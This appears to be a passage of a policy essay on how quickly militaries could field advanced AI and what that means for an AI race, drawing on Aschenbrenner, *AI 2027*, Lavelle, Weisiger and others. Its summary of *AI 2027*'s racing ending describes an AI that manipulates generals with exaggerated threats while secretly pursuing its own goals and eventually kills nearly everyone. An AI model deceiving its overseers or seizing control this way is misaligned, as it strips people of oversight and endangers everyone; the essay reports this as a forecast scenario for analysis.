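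His argument explains well why armed forces may start using AI quickly, even before a war, but it is less convincing about how soon they will use it well. Internal constraints such as annual budgets and officers' careers also slow armed forces down, and these kept Marines in Iraq waiting more than two years for mine-resistant vehicles despite the same incentives. Secrecy can also slow fielding by hiding a fault from people who could correct it.

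Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers that could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks a lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and he puts the dead at 292 for the coalition and 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. If research sped up very suddenly, he thinks even a lead of months might be enough.

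The Gulf War is good evidence that a large technological lead can be decisive, but the coalition's lead was in equipment it had already fielded. Its crews had trained with their stealth aircraft and guided bombs before the war. Faster research would raise the stakes of adoption as much as those of invention. If research in both countries ran ten times as fast, each month of fielded lead would equal ten months of progress at today's pace. A's two-month lead in the wartime example would equal 20 months, but its 16-month deficit in peacetime would equal more than 13 years.

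Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest for cyberattacks, since a small specialist unit could use a new model from a data centre without waiting for a factory to build anything. He suggests that an early superintelligence might disable a rival's forces by hacking before its owner had built any new weapons. Scharre also expects AI to change cyberwarfare much faster than physical combat, but he notes that defenders could use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before an attack, provided they install the repairs. Attackers may move first because they can tolerate software that behaves unpredictably, while defenders have to trust the software they run in their own networks.

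### Wartime factories in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might advance from 2025, applies the wartime objection to industry. In both of its endings, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories and officials waive the usual rules. The scenario acknowledges that "the bottleneck is physical", so it needs an explanation of how factories could work faster.

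The United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. In one ending, the scenario forecasts a million robots a month by the middle of 2028. The precedent is the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks. The scenario assumes that a similar conversion would go about five times faster under superintelligent management, with AIs tracking every supplier and telling each worker by video call where to put each part. It describes the fivefold speedup as a reasonable guess that is very uncertain.

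In the ending of *AI 2027* where the United States and China keep racing, neither country is at war when the military buildup starts. The American AI convinces the military that China is developing terrifying weapons, and promises weapons to counter them. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Generals overcome their discomfort about removing people from decisions, but the AI they trust is secretly pursuing its own goals and eventually kills nearly everyone. In this story, fear is enough to make both countries move at wartime speed, and some of the delays it removes might have protected people. *AI 2027* presents both of its endings as forecasts and does not recommend either.

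Even under these assumptions, fielding takes roughly a year. In the racing ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, when the Chinese project is about three months behind, and both countries have large numbers of new weapons by 2029. A story cannot prove how long fielding would take, but even in one so favourable to speed, the American lead does not produce a military victory.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, distinguishes two kinds of limit in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Some limits, such as a shortage of computing power, slow the improvement of AI itself, while others, such as the time it takes to build a factory, slow its effect on the economy. Rapid improvement in AI would directly overcome only the first kind. The wartime objection holds only if both kinds are overcome, at least for weapons that have to be manufactured.

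### Why cleverness may not be enough

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, accepts that AGI could shorten military innovation from decades to weeks, but he argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that other things will be scarce once intelligence is plentiful. A laboratory still has to make a new material and measure its properties, a test range has to try out the prototype, and a factory has to obtain parts and rearrange its production lines. In the hypothetical 41-month wartime schedule used earlier, instant development would save only 12 months.

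Designers also need information from the fighting. Lavelle's example is the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War. Pilots reported that early versions had poor range and performed badly at altitude, and engineers improved the plane by fitting a different engine, the Merlin. An AI could redesign an aircraft much faster, but only after someone had flown the first version and reported its faults.

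Lavelle assumes that robots will remain clumsy at much of the work of building weapons. If AI soon learns to control them well, factories will be a smaller obstacle than he expects. Someone would still have to build the robots first, so better control software would not remove the initial delay.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even a perfect military planner would often fail, because enemies learn to be unpredictable. If a defender chooses at random which of two roads to mine, the best possible planner will send its troops down the mined road half the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on deception, but it was also very risky, since faster French and British commanders might have cut off the advancing army. An AI could find the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still fail.

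Enemies also attack whatever is hurting them most. Weisiger expects that AI-guided equipment would not survive long in a war between advanced armies, so the rate of resupply would limit its effect. Suppose an army starts with 10,000 new drones, loses a fifth of them each month and receives 500 replacements a month. However well the AI flew each drone, the stock would gradually fall towards 2,500, where monthly losses equal deliveries.

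Weisiger notes that an AI has no reliable way to break into a computer disconnected from outside networks. Russia had strong reasons to use its best cyber weapons against Ukraine, yet it never disabled the country. That failure is better evidence of the limits of human attackers than of a much more capable AI, but disconnecting computers would obstruct both.

Weisiger is more persuasive about a rival that is slightly behind than about one that is decades behind. He himself says the 2003 Iraq War taught poorly prepared armies not to fight an elite opponent conventionally, and Aschenbrenner draws much the same lesson from the 1991 war. They disagree mainly about whether AI could put one great power decades ahead of another before the other could respond.

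Nuclear weapons limit what even a large lead could achieve. Aschenbrenner thinks superior sensors and tiny drones could find and destroy a rival's missiles and submarines. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that the attacker could never rehearse such a complex operation under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect computers and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

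Simple arithmetic supports Fearon. If a country has 100 nuclear launchers and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99.9 per cent still leaves a one-in-ten risk that at least one survives. This assumes that the failures are independent, whereas a single mistake about where submarines hide could save many launchers at once. But nuclear weapons chiefly protect a country's most vital interests. They offer less protection to allies and disputed territory, and most countries don't have them.

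### Three uses of AI

The delays a crisis would remove depend on how a force uses the AI. This table gives a judgment on three uses at each stage of fielding, assuming the crisis is serious enough that officials waive rules and spend freely.

| Stage | Analysis and planning software | Guidance for existing drones | Wholly new weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and budget | Mostly removed | Mostly removed | Mostly removed |
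| Development | Little needed | Shortened | Shortened, mainly if AI does the design |
| Testing | Shortened, at some risk | Shortened by combat data | Limited by test ranges |
| Production | Computers may be scarce | Cameras and computers needed | Mostly remains |
| Installation | Secret networks take time | Each drone model needs tuning | Mostly remains |
| Training | Short for simple tasks | Short | Mostly remains |
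| Tactics | Remains for major decisions | Little change | Mostly remains |

A crisis would speed up the use of analysis and planning software most. Companies have already built the models, and much of the remaining delay comes from security approval, contracts and permission to use data. A defence ministry could waive much of this process in days, and staff could then start using the software to summarise reports or search satellite images within weeks. A shortage of computing capacity would last longer, because new data centres need chips and electricity.

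AI for harder planning tasks would also take longer to adopt. Shashank Joshi of The Economist told ChinaTalk that he expects more transformative effects from software that helps commanders coordinate a battle than from software that finds things in intelligence data. Coordination software may combine phone records, radio signals and satellite images into one picture of the enemy. But commanders would have to change how they make decisions and learn when to reject the software's advice, and although a crisis would motivate them to do this, they would have little time. Many Ukrainian units similarly had to change their habits to use Delta.

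Guidance for existing drones is an intermediate case. Terminal guidance took one to two years to spread in Ukraine, even during a war. A country could now adopt it faster because the technology is proven, but no faster than it could get the drones and the extra hardware they need.

A force would need little retraining if each drone guided itself to a target chosen by its pilot. Horowitz imagines one person supervising perhaps 50 such weapons, and suggests they might work better without communicating, since an enemy could jam or hack their messages. Coordinated swarms would be a much larger change. Scharre said in an interview that armies have squads, platoons and companies largely because one commander cannot give orders to 10,000 soldiers directly. A swarm could coordinate itself on that scale, but a force would have to work out how to command it. Scharre expects the shift to swarms to take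 several decades.

Most of the delays in fielding wholly new weapons would remain in a crisis. Germany's V-2 and first jet fighter took about two years to reach combat even in wartime. AI could shorten the design work and let crews practise in simulators before the weapons arrived. It could also use simulated tests to find faults in the weapons, although engineers would need physical tests to check the simulator. Fielding a new weapon in one to two years would therefore be fast, unless robots could build factories as quickly as *AI 2027* supposes. Crews would still need combat experience to work out their tactics.

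### When the war starts and how long it lasts

A shorter lag helps only if the war outlasts it. In the wartime example, A fields the capability after 12 months and B fields it after 14. A three-month war that began on the day of A's breakthrough would end nine months before A's forces could use the capability. A 13-month war would give A one month in which only its forces had the capability, and a war of 14 months or more would give it two. The enemy might find a countermeasure within those two months, as Germany did soon after Britain began using Window.

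Software can matter in a shorter war. If A and B each needed one month to field a planning tool, and A still had its eight-month capability lead, only A would have the tool for the last two months of a three-month war. Most of the delay in fielding such software is administrative, so a capability lead in AI would probably help first in analysis, planning and cyberattacks, while a new aircraft designed by the same AI would arrive after the war had ended.

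The result also depends on when the crisis begins. The example assumes that wartime speed begins as soon as A has the capability. Suppose the crisis begins eight months later, just as B catches up, and that the work each country has already done still counts. A has then completed 8 of its 60 peacetime months, or 13 per cent of the work. It needs another 10.4 months at wartime speed, while B needs only six. B's forces would have the capability more than four months before A's.

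With these numbers, B would field the capability first if the crisis began more than two and a half months after A's breakthrough, because B's quicker forces get more done in any time after they catch up. In reality, some peacetime work would be of little use in a war, and the breakthrough itself might lead a government to order wartime speed. But a country that expects a future crisis to turn its laboratory lead into a military one should ask how soon that crisis would have to come.

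### What this means for racing

If delays are long in both peace and war, the first country to get advanced AI gains little early military advantage, especially if its rival's armed forces adapt faster. It could still want the best AI for economic reasons. Horowitz points out that a technology like electricity affects national power partly by making a country richer, which lets it spend more on its armed forces. That effect also depends on how well companies and public services use the technology.

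If militaries can field new AI quickly even in peacetime, a country that leads in AI capability will also lead in fielded systems almost at once. The argument for racing is strongest in this case, which is most plausible for cyberattacks and other uses that run entirely on computers. Even then, the lead would last only until the rival caught up or found a countermeasure, unless the leader could first use it to do something irreversible.

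If lags are short only in war, a capability lead is militarily useful in only a few circumstances. If the chance of a major war starting is 2 per cent a year, the chance that one starts during an eight-month lead is about 1.3 per cent, and the war would also have to last long enough for the new equipment to arrive. A government has to weigh this benefit against the danger of rushing. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy, warns that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and that the consequences will grow as AI improves.

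Racing could also make war more likely. Karl Mueller, a political scientist writing in the same collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A government might attack because it wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Horowitz considers such a sudden attack very unlikely. The attacker would have to believe that AGI is a single finishing line, that coming second is worthless, and that it knows when and what to strike. It would also be attacking a nuclear-armed country.

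Long lags might calm such fears, but only if leaders know about the lags. Weisiger thinks military AI will be politically destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. Slow fielding can also create uncertainty. Scharre points out that a country can count its rival's tanks and aircraft but cannot easily tell whose software is better. A rival might know that a new model exists but not whether the other country's army can use it. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it. Brundage, by contrast, sees speed as the danger. Kreps's remedy also relies on countries being open with each other, and a tight race gives them strong reasons not to be.

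The fielded-lead formula is an argument for preparing to adopt AI instead of racing to build it. Each month cut from A's lag adds as much to its fielded lead as another month of capability lead. If A halved its wartime lag from 12 months to six, its fielded lead would rise from two months to eight. Extending its capability lead from eight months to 14 would have the same effect, but B could undo that by copying the model. Preparation also helps if B's laboratories are ahead, and it has some value against ordinary threats even if AGI never arrives.

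Lavelle's proposals for the Modern War Institute are mostly of this kind. He wants factories that can switch quickly between designs, and steady orders for cheap, short-lived equipment to keep them busy. He also wants to expand laboratories and test ranges, and to connect every ship, aircraft and patrol to satellites that can send their data home within seconds. Most of these projects take years, so a government has to start them before a crisis. They are also expensive, and a connected force gives hackers more to attack.

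Preparing to adopt AI could also alarm a rival, since a flexible drone factory can look like preparation for war. Another risk is that an unsafe system could become easier to deploy in a hurry. Spending part of the preparation budget on testers would reduce this second risk.

Preparation can't replace good AI entirely, because it can save a country no more time than that country's own lag. Suppose B's laboratories were three years ahead of A's and B had a wartime lag of six months. A's forces would be 30 months behind even if they could field every new model on the day A built it. Preparing is the better investment while the leading countries are months apart and the technology spreads quickly, as Scharre believes it does. If one country could keep a lead of several years, the case for racing would be much stronger.
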